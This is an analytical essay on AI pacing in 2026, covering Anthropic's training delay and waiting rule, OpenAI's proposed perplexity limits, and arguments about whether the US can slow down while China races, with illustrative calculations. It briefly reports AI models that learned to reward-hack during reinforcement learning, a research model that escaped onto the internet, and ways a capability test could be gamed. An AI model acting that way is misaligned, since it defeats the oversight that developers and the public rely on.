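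On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This was the first big slowdown of the year that didn't follow an incident. Amodei said the delay was a proactive step to improve the alignment of Anthropic's models and the security of their weights. The company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*.

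Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety projects. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that customers could still use all of its existing models. The staff transfer may matter more than the delay. If Anthropic had only delayed the run by six weeks, the same people could have used that time to improve its design, and the finished model might have been almost as advanced.

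The commercial cost is hard to estimate. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had listed on the stock market eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic could therefore afford a short delay, but its new shareholders may object to a long one. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the obvious question was whether any other company would do the same. None seems to have done so in the first few days.

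Amodei does not think Anthropic can simply stop. In the November essay, he argues that a careful company can lead the rest of the industry to adopt better practices, because rivals copy what attracts recruits and customers. It has the most influence when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds everyone up. Amodei says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. If the policy's promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead means anything, late 2026 was a good time to keep it, though Amodei presented the decision as voluntary.

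### The 14-day wait

Anthropic introduced an experimental rule requiring it to wait 14 days before using a new model in research that makes later models more capable. The rule addresses recursive self-improvement, which could otherwise happen faster than people can check each new model. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

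A fixed wait has little effect while progress is slow, but a large one if progress becomes very fast. Suppose each generation of models helps to build the next, and a generation takes 60 days without any wait. Adding a 14-day wait that doesn't overlap with other work makes it 74 days, which slows the pace by about a fifth. If AI shortened the work to 14 days, the same wait would halve the pace. A company that always waited 14 days could complete at most 26 generations a year, however fast the work became. With a 90-day wait, it could complete at most four.

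But under the rule, a company can still make each generation a bigger jump and keep using its previous model for research in the meantime. Outsiders would also need to know when a model was finished and what it was doing inside the company, which embedded evaluators could check. The rule is new, so nobody knows yet whether Anthropic will keep it if a rival without such a rule starts to pull ahead.

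### OpenAI's limits and the argument over perplexity

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. The proposal, written with Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before going past each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

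OpenAI stopped no work under this proposal and said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. It argued that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. A shared limit is attractive because companies could keep competing below it, so none would have to fall behind the others to be careful. But it depends on being able to tell when a model has reached the limit.

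OpenAI suggested perplexity as a measure. It had published the logarithm of perplexity for its own models earlier in November. A model with a perplexity of 2 predicts text as well, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options for each next piece. Developers can measure perplexity at any point in pretraining and forecast it fairly well beforehand, so they could in principle predict when a model would reach a limit.

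A limit on perplexity would also adjust to sudden changes in pace. If developers had to stop and prove their safeguards work each time log-perplexity fell by 0.05, OpenAI would have reached a checkpoint about every 27 months at the rate METR calculated for 2022 to early 2026. At the faster rate since then, it would reach one about every four months.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

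OpenAI's record supports the first objection, because a limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A company approaching the limit would also have an incentive to game the test by making its model look less capable than it was. For instance, it could remove text resembling the test sample from the training data, so that the model predicted the sample badly but was just as good at everything else.

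The third objection is the most serious for safety. Both companies traced that summer's misbehaviour partly to reinforcement learning, in which models had learned to get a high score by any means available. If developers agreed to limit pretraining and then put the spare computing power into reinforcement learning, they might get more of the behaviour that led them to slow down. Perplexity could still be one useful measure among several. Both companies want developers to prove their safeguards before crossing a capability threshold, and they disagree mainly about how to measure capability.

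### The case that nothing really slowed

Sceptics say that the companies get credit for caution while the race goes on. Gizmodo thought that Anthropic's call for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" let it pose as a champion of safety without taking much initiative. Dave Karpf pointed out that Amodei's worries led him to ask for a slowdown but not to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the embedded evaluators as a poor copy of bank supervisors, who are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

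Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". The companies had chosen when to stop, what counted as fixed and when to start again. Freedman said that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify its models' alignment.

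The companies reply that pacing development never meant stopping it, and Amodei expects progress to keep seeming fast. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended OpenAI's August pause by arguing that it matters whether developers give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard, not how long the delay lasts.

This is a fair answer to the complaint that models kept coming out, since a company that fixes a problem in two weeks has no reason to wait six months. But it doesn't answer the complaint about who decides. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to restart after its August pause, and a month later a research model got onto the internet. Either those safeguards were inadequate from the start or the models had become too capable for them, and outsiders couldn't tell which before the second incident. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger,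 but six weeks is only about an eighth of a year.

### What has survived competition

Developers have stopped part of their training for a few weeks, held back a release, moved staff to safety work and used computing power for monitoring. Except for Anthropic's November delay, they did most of this in response to a specific problem, and each company decided for itself when the problem was solved. They evidently considered the lost time and resources acceptable, even with close domestic competitors.

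Anthropic's promise to stop regardless of its rivals lasted less than two and a half years, and the company dropped it before having to carry it out in full. Anthropic gave competition as its reason but didn't single out China. The promise that replaced it depends on Anthropic being ahead, so it may no longer apply if Anthropic falls behind.

No leading developer has yet kept its best model unreleased while a rival took its customers with a better one, or paused all frontier training for several months. None has publicly capped the computing power it uses for research. The companies have discussed a joint pause but have not held one, and outsiders have not had the power to decide when any of the pauses should end.

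The record therefore shows that competition does not make every slowdown impossible, but it provides much less evidence about long ones. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, so an American developer could lose that much time and still be ahead of every Chinese company, though it could fall behind another American one.

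## The argument that the US cannot slow down because China will not

"We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 at an event held by the news site Breitbart. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." According to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), he also said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for an immediate pause the week before, after several incidents in which AI models went rogue.

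Others had made the same case earlier. Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused to work on safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). When several prominent scientists called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a ban in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

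The most developed version of this argument dates from June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *The free world must prevail* as part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that authoritarian governments could use it to conquer other countries and control their own people completely. He thought China could compete once its leaders took the technology seriously. In his view, a close race would force both sides to abandon caution, but a "healthy lead" would give the democracies some room for error. They could use part of that lead to spend extra time on safety at the most dangerous moment.

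This version is stronger than Bessent's because it starts from the premise that AI is dangerous. If AI will be most dangerous a few years from now, the more careful side should want to be well ahead then, and any months it gives up today would leave it with less of a lead to use.

In either version, the argument needs four premises:

1. China would keep up its pace while the United States slowed down.
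2. China would overtake the United States as a result.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger that slowing down removes.
4. No arrangement could slow both countries together.

If any of these is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. The fourth depends largely on whether each country could check what the other was doing. Bessent himself seems to think some cooperation is possible. In November he announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow down.

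### Whether China would keep its pace

Chinese companies would almost certainly keep building AI if American companies slowed down, but the argument holds only if they would also keep building it just as fast.

Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute cited as evidence a path to superintelligence set out by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, and backed by more than $53 billion of investment. That shows ambition, but Wu sounded less certain after the November 2026 rule on rented chips.

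The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that American progress speeds up Chinese progress. Their best example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it had built the model, but the release proved that the approach worked. Competitors then knew where to put their effort, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Progress has also spread between American companies. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

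If Arbel and Tokson are right, an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too, but only partly. Arbel and Tokson also say that o1 shifted the competition from computing power towards algorithms, where Chinese developers could come up with their own ideas. Those developers would then not depend entirely on new American releases.

China's pace may also depend on how it interprets American behaviour. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing as developing AI mainly with the aim of getting to artificial general intelligence before anyone else. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, they argue that racing could push a rival into racing too. They start with a table of payoffs that represents the case for racing:

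| What the two countries do | Payoffs in the case for racing | Payoffs after their criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

They lower the payoff when both countries race, because that adds danger, and the payoff for racing alone, because a lead might not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does. But racing still never does worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, both choices give a payoff of 3. If the rival races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. With these numbers, a country gains from holding back only if it has some influence over its rival.

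We can calculate how much influence is needed. If the rival is certain to race when you do, racing is worth 1 to you, and holding back is worth 3 multiplied by the chance that the rival holds back too. Restraint is therefore better if that chance is more than one in three. With the original payoffs, it would have to be more than two in three. These thresholds are only illustrative, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes. But they show that the argument depends on how likely China is to hold back if the US does, whereas Bessent treated China's behaviour as certain.

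Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival will race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic, partly because neither country is yet in an all-out race. What is known about the Chinese government's aims supports this view. It is less clear that American restraint would influence companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, which compete with each other as well as with American developers.

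### Whether China would overtake

How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead, which Bessent has described differently at different times. In April 2026 he put it at three to six months, as Curtis reported in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. In late May he said that China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. Also in May, the US government's own testers put DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind.

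Suppose every American developer works at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress. The table shows where the two countries would end up if Chinese developers continued at full speed, and if they slowed by a quarter because they had less to copy. These figures are illustrative.

| American lead at the start | Chinese pace unchanged | Chinese pace falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
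| 3 months | China 3 months ahead | Level |
| 8 months | US 2 months ahead | US 5 months ahead |

So a long slowdown might let China overtake the US, but not every slowdown would. The table also leaves out recursive self-improvement, which could make it harder to catch up after falling behind.

Arbel and Tokson question what it would mean for China to win. The space race ended when Americans landed on the Moon, but military AI has no such endpoint because each side keeps adding capabilities. Weapons invented in one country have usually spread to others that could build them, and software spreads more easily than weapons. In their view, a country could make its lead permanent only by using it to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten the rival with annihilation. They think officials who mean this by winning should say so.

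They argue that the economic case for racing is even weaker. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, which protects the first company to enter the market, but most AI models don't work like this. Customers can switch to whichever model is cheaper, faster or better.

Some leads do last, as Arbel and Tokson admit. The West has kept its advantage in extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft for decades, because these depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. AI depends on chips as well as software, so a lead in AI may last longer than a lead in software alone. Even a short lead in finding software vulnerabilities can matter a great deal.

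The best reason to think that AI does have something like a finish line is recursive self-improvement, but Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would produce a lasting lead. They point out that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and that chips, factories and electricity would hold back even an AI that was very good at research. They wrote that in May 2026, before OpenAI published its perplexity figures. The recent jump in those figures, whatever its cause, is a reason to be less confident in diminishing returns than they were.

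Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country's power over its rivals may depend on how far ahead its AI is. People who favour racing often assume that reaching some level of capability gives a country power over everyone below it. But if capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large lead is hard to open up when the other side can steal or distil the leading model.

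This should reassure Americans who fear being overtaken, because a small Chinese lead would not be decisive either. The United States would also have other ways to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal under which each country would sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, starting with covert action or cyberattacks and using missiles only as a last resort. They think it might gain some time but could also start a war, and that it would stop working once better algorithms made huge data centres unnecessary.

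### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger of speed

Several American politicians regard falling behind as the greater danger. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Senator Jim Banks said that if the Chinese won, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026, *Sen. Banks on AI*). None of these statements includes an estimate of how likely either danger is.

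*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and argues that this is a reason not to race. It describes three dangers that a country would have to get through, one after another, to win.

To win a race to superintelligence, the US would first have to avoid a war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. China might not attack if it didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then the US would have no reason to race. It also might not attack if the US kept its progress secret, but that is unlikely given the size of the data centres involved. If China held off because it thought it could win, the race would have to be close, which would leave the US no spare time for safety. Preventing China from stealing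 the research would make it harder for China to keep up, but would also give it more reason to attack.

The winner would then have to keep control of the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the chance of losing control, but they argue that if AI would give a decisive advantage, losing control of it is both more likely and more harmful. Other countries could keep up with an AI that improved gradually, so a decisive advantage would require one that improved very quickly, which would leave engineers less time to work out how to control it. A system able to defeat the world's armies could also do the most damage if it escaped.

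Finally, even if the US won, a race meant to protect democracy from China could end American democracy. A company, official or small group in charge of such a system would have overwhelming power at home as well as abroad, which would make a coup much easier.

The argument about war is stronger against building superintelligence at all than against building it quickly. If the United States slowed down but still built it first, China would have just as much reason to feel threatened. More time might help both countries reach an understanding, but only if they used it for that. The arguments about control and democracy apply more directly to pace, because engineers and legislators could both use the extra time.

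Rendall and colleagues also describe three dangers, although theirs are losing the race, causing a war and losing control of AI. On the first, they argue that at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. That is a good reason not to start a race, but a weaker reason to slow down for someone who thinks one is already under way, since slowing down would make losing more likely.

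Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to a deliberate attack. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed country over its data centres would be extremely risky. But the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They also worry that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, more likely to turn into war.

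Rendall and colleagues then raise several problems with Aschenbrenner's plan to get ahead first and use the lead to work on safety later. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. The United States would then have to persuade or force China to accept its safety rules, or overthrow the Chinese government without doing intolerable damage. An American monopoly could also produce an American dictator. Finally, the plan relies on the US government wanting to use its lead for safety, and they doubt that the Trump administration does. That last problem is serious for anyone who justifies moving fast now by promising to be careful later, because a government that says it can't slow down with an eight-month lead may well say the same with a longer one.

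Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that solving the technical problem of control would remove only one danger. People could still use an obedient AI to seize power, a rival could start a war to prevent that, and societies could break down under too many rapid changes or gradually hand over their decisions to machines. Dealing with these dangers takes laws, negotiations and public debate, none of which AI can speed up much.

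They also consider the objection that researchers need powerful models to learn how to make powerful models safe, so a slowdown would delay safety research along with everything else. They answer that a slowdown would give researchers longer with each generation of models. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation is at the frontier for half as long, and researchers learn less from it before a more dangerous one arrives. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use to a developer that can't stop when a model fails them. Their answer seems right as long as companies use the extra time for safety.

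### Where the critics disagree

The critics agree that racing is a mistake but not about whether superintelligence would bring lasting dominance.

| Source | Would superintelligence bring lasting dominance? | What this means for a race |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Yes, for whoever gets it first | The democracies must get there first, with time to spare |
| Katzke and Futerman | They assume so, but only if it arrives in a sudden leap | The bigger the prize, the more dangerous the race |
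| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Perhaps, but probably only with a large gap | The prize is worth less than its supporters think |
| Arbel and Tokson | Only if the winner conquers or disables its rival | There is no race to win |
| Rendall and colleagues | Possibly, though it is very hard to predict | Fear of it could cause a war even if it is mistaken |

A critic of racing can't combine all these arguments, because they rest on conflicting assumptions. If Arbel and Tokson are right that advantages soon disappear, Beijing has less reason to attack an American project, and Katzke and Futerman's warning about war is much weaker. If superintelligence would be decisive, Bessent is right that falling behind would be a disaster. A critic can still argue against racing on either assumption.

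Most of these critics also argue against racing, which is not quite the same as arguing for a slowdown. A country can stop treating first place as its main goal and still develop AI quickly. Arbel and Tokson, for example, think an American lead is worth having and want the government to protect it by investing in chips and energy. They object that talk of a race stops officials from weighing the costs and benefits of AI regulation as they would for medicines or cars.

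### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how these disagreements affect the decision. The numbers are illustrative.

Suppose that developing AI at full speed carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and that slowing down would cut this to 10%. Roussel and colleagues also use 15% in their model, based partly on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The 10% is just an assumption. If a catastrophe costs 100, slowing down saves

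(15% − 10%) × 100 = 5.

Suppose that the benefit of slowing down is 5 and the harm from a Chinese lead is 20. If slowing down makes a Chinese lead 20 percentage points more likely, the expected harm is 20% × 20 = 4, which is less than the benefit, so the United States should slow down. If it makes a Chinese lead 40 points more likely, the expected harm is 8, and the United States should not slow down. The two choices are equally good at 25 points.

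China's AI could cause a catastrophe too. Suppose for simplicity that the United States is certain to stay ahead at full speed, and that the leading country determines the risk. If China would be as careful as a slowed-down America, the calculation doesn't change. But if a leading China ran a 25% chance of catastrophe, 15 points above America's 10%, the harm from a Chinese lead would rise by 15% × 100 = 15. The total becomes 35, and 20% × 35 = 7, so slowing down is no longer worthwhile.

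| Case | Gain from slowing | Cost of a Chinese lead | Added chance of a Chinese lead | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 5 | 20 | 20% | 4 | Slow down |
| Slowing uses up more of the lead | 5 | 20 | 40% | 8 | Carry on |
| A Chinese lead would be lasting | 5 | 60 | 20% | 12 | Carry on |
| Slowing cuts the risk to 5% | 10 | 20 | 40% | 8 | Slow down |
| China runs a 25% risk | 5 | 35 | 20% | 7 | Carry on |

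People who disagree about slowing down often disagree about only one of these numbers. The gain depends on whether developers can use the extra time to make AI safer. The harm from a Chinese lead depends mostly on whether the lead would last, on which the critics are divided, and on what Beijing would do with it. The chance of a Chinese lead depends on how far ahead the United States is, how long it slows down and how much Chinese developers rely on copying.

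The cost of a catastrophe matters as well. Someone who thinks that human extinction would be vastly worse than any Chinese lead can ignore the cost of the lead and simply compare the chances of catastrophe. With a 20% chance of handing the lead to a China that runs a 25% risk, the overall chance is

(80% × 10%) + (20% × 25%) = 13%,

which is still lower than the 15% from carrying on at full speed. China's risk would have to be above 35% before an American slowdown made a catastrophe more likely. So a reckless China is a reason not to slow down only if it is very reckless, or if its lead would be terrible for other reasons.

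Katzke and Futerman give a contrasting example, in which an American government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. The government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds it. The result depends heavily on that judgement. If a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control, the government should hold back once it considers Chinese dominance less than about 44% as bad as losing control. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that Rendall and colleagues quote, compares this kind of reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

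The calculation also treats the numbers as independent, but they may not be. American restraint could make Chinese developers more careful by easing the pressure on them, or less careful if they saw a chance to get ahead. A Chinese company in second place could still cause a disaster. American speed would not prevent that, so this part of the risk is not a reason to hurry.

### What Americans think

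Surveys suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development, but the ones Roussel and colleagues cite in their paper don't show whether Americans would accept it if China did not slow down. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. About 60% supported the institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the institute. But other pollsters have also found widespread concern. In 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI poses risks to humanity, and 43% of people in a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that it could cause human extinction.

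As Roussel and colleagues describe them, none of these questions mentions China. A person who says nobody should build superintelligence yet may be imagining a rule that everyone follows, and might answer differently if only American companies had to follow it. To find out whether the public accepts Bessent's argument, a pollster would need to ask whether the United States should slow down even if China did not, and how much of the American lead people would be willing to give up.

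## Whether chip controls buy time to slow down

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Dario Amodei argued for chip controls on the grounds that a country can slow down without falling behind only if it has a lead. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, the United States would have to worry both that Chinese AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate everyone else.

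Amodei agreed with opponents of AI legislation that China would jump ahead if the US simply slowed itself down. But a country can stay ahead either by going faster or by holding its rival back, and going faster leaves less time to be careful. Amodei argued that chip controls widen the US lead without using up that time.

### The lead Anthropic wants

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the US has closed the loopholes in its chip controls, disrupted distillation and promoted American AI abroad. American models are 12–24 months ahead, so when an American developer makes a leap as big as Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the US has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese companies sell cheap, adequate AI around the world, and Chinese military hackers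 have broken into more of the world's infrastructure.

Anthropic expects developers in the second scenario to feel more pressure to release models early. It adds that Chinese developers, who would then be close to the frontier, disclose little about safety. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. The scenarios describe what Anthropic hopes for and fears, but they aren't evidence that tighter controls would work, because they assume it.

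Amodei was more specific about policy in his September essay. He asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He believed these measures, if done well, could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Two months later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips, which covers part of what he asked for.

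Anthropic wants the controls to help produce a US lead over China of 12 to 24 months. In May 2026 the US government's testers put DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind. For that gap to reach 12 months by May 2028, Chinese developers would have to make 20 months' worth of American progress in 24 months, or advance about 17% more slowly than the Americans. For it to reach 24 months, they would have to make only eight months' worth, or advance two-thirds more slowly. The average lag since 2023 has been about seven months, so Chinese developers seem to have roughly kept pace so far. The lower end of Anthropic's range looks achievable, but the upper end would require the controls to work far better than they have until now.

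### What a slowdown costs

Suppose that both countries normally progress at the same rate, so that the lead stays constant. If the leader works at a fraction f of full speed for T months, it makes fT months' worth of normal progress. Suppose too that a share k of the rival's progress depends on copying the leader and slows down with it, while the rest continues at full speed. The rival then makes (1 − k)T + kfT months' worth, and the lead shrinks by the difference:

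(1 − k)T + kfT − fT = (1 − f)(1 − k)T

A leader that runs at half speed for six months loses 3 months of its lead if the rival copies nothing (k = 0), and 1.5 months if half of the rival's progress depends on copying (k = 0.5).

In the formula, (1 − f)T is the delay, or how much later the leader reaches any level of capability. Each month of delay therefore shortens the lead by 1 − k months, whether the leader stops completely for a short time or slows down for longer.

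| What the leader does | Delay (months) | Lead lost if k = 0 | Lead lost if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops completely for six weeks | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Half speed for six months | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Half speed for a year | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Half speed for two years | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Half speed for four years | 24 | 24 | 12 |

Amodei wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. A one-year delay would turn an eight-month US lead into a four-month Chinese lead if China copied nothing, but the United States would still be two months ahead if half of China's progress depended on copying. A two-year delay would use up even the 24-month lead in Anthropic's best case, unless China relied on copying.

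The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November used up far less of the American lead. If every American developer had stopped all work for six weeks, the country would have lost at most 1.4 months of its lead. But only Anthropic delayed anything, and it put off pretraining while continuing its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low.

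Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, also thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any lead Anthropic hopes for. He would pause AI research now and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would have the United States go as slowly as it could without losing to China, and try to slow China as well.

The existing lead was therefore more than enough for everything American developers did in 2026, but even a much longer lead would be too short for what Lifland wants. Tighter controls would help most with slowdowns between these extremes, lasting from several months to a few years.

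Part of Anthropic's plan, a crackdown on distillation, would also make a slowdown use up the American lead faster. It would reduce k, so China would lose less when American developers eased off. With an eight-month lead and k at 0.5, the United States could delay for 16 months before China drew level. If a crackdown increased the lead to 12 months but cut k to 0.2, the United States could delay for only 15. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a longer lead doesn't always allow a longer slowdown.

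Chip controls may also slow the work Chinese developers do for themselves, an effect the formula leaves out. If a shortage of chips held China to three-quarters of full American speed, American developers could slow to three-quarters too and lose none of their lead. This is the best version of the argument for controls, because the US could keep to the slower pace for as long as the controls worked.

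These calculations depend on American developers slowing down together, because chip controls don't protect one American company from another. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

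A government with a long lead might decide to extend it rather than slow down. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development. He said that the US was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Treasury Secretary Bessent had said that the US couldn't pause because China wouldn't, but Trump cited the American lead while dismissing a slowdown.

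Anthropic's preferred scenario doesn't include a slowdown either. In it, the democracies use their "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI. Controls can even help American developers speed up by leaving more chips for them to buy or rent, as the November rule may do in Asia.

Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) made a similar point about Anthropic. The Chinese state newspaper listed the company's recent deals for computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its work, but Anthropic had by then disclosed that it had paused some training over the summer. A company can also use extra chips to serve customers or test its models without training the next one sooner. But contracts this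 large increase a company's need for revenue, which makes a long slowdown harder to afford.

Supporters of controls can reply that a lead only makes a slowdown possible, and that a law is needed to make one happen. Amodei pointed out in 2025 that the same law can bind every Western developer, but not both American and Chinese ones. A longer lead would also remove opponents' main argument against such a law. That might persuade a legislator who sincerely fears China, but not one who mainly wants American companies to grow. People who support controls for the sake of safety therefore have good reason to ask for a law at the same time, because controls alone may just give American developers more chips.

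### How China answered the September calls

Chinese officials and state media treated Amodei's essay as an attack on China. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and observes that the ministry treated an executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, and that he wanted all parties to cooperate on that governance.

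The analysts quoted in state media mostly attacked Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said a company raises its valuation by persuading people that its technology will decide the fate of nations. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, called the proposed slowdown a way for the front-runners to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers against everyone else.

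Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, made the most serious criticism. In the Global Times report that People's Daily Online republished, he said that Amodei contradicted himself by accepting that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation while asking Washington to hold China back. *The Cairo Review* had argued similarly in 2025 that American controls had blocked progress towards international safety rules, which can't work without China. Similarly, in the model of lead and enmity described earlier, a control stops helping if it increases the rival's resentment as much as it increases the lead.

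Some Americans who worry about AI share this concern. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that if Washington was going to put winning the race first, it should at least "try and actually win it". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked in the comments whether this wasn't the exact opposite of what would encourage international cooperation. Another reader replied that Mowshowitz would prefer that nobody build superintelligence soon, but was arguing that even people who want a race should support the controls.

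Anthropic argues that China is more likely to cooperate if the United States has a large lead to bargain with. This is plausible, but a lead helps in bargaining only if the US is willing to give something up. Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", so China would not get the concession it presumably wants most.

The two governments have cooperated in some ways despite their hostility over chips. Trump and Xi met less than two weeks after the commerce ministry's criticism, and the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei applauded. China also kept its minerals ban suspended after the November rule. That hostility could do more damage to an agreement that required each side to trust the other with its own safety, and neither government has yet tried to make one.

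### Whether China will outgrow the controls

The controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips, and once those chips are good enough, the controls will no longer protect the American lead. Mowshowitz mocked a version of this argument by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu. They had described a lunch in China at which someone joked that America should sanction the men's football team too, so that it would improve. Mowshowitz replied that China's competing well despite a handicap is no reason to remove the handicap.

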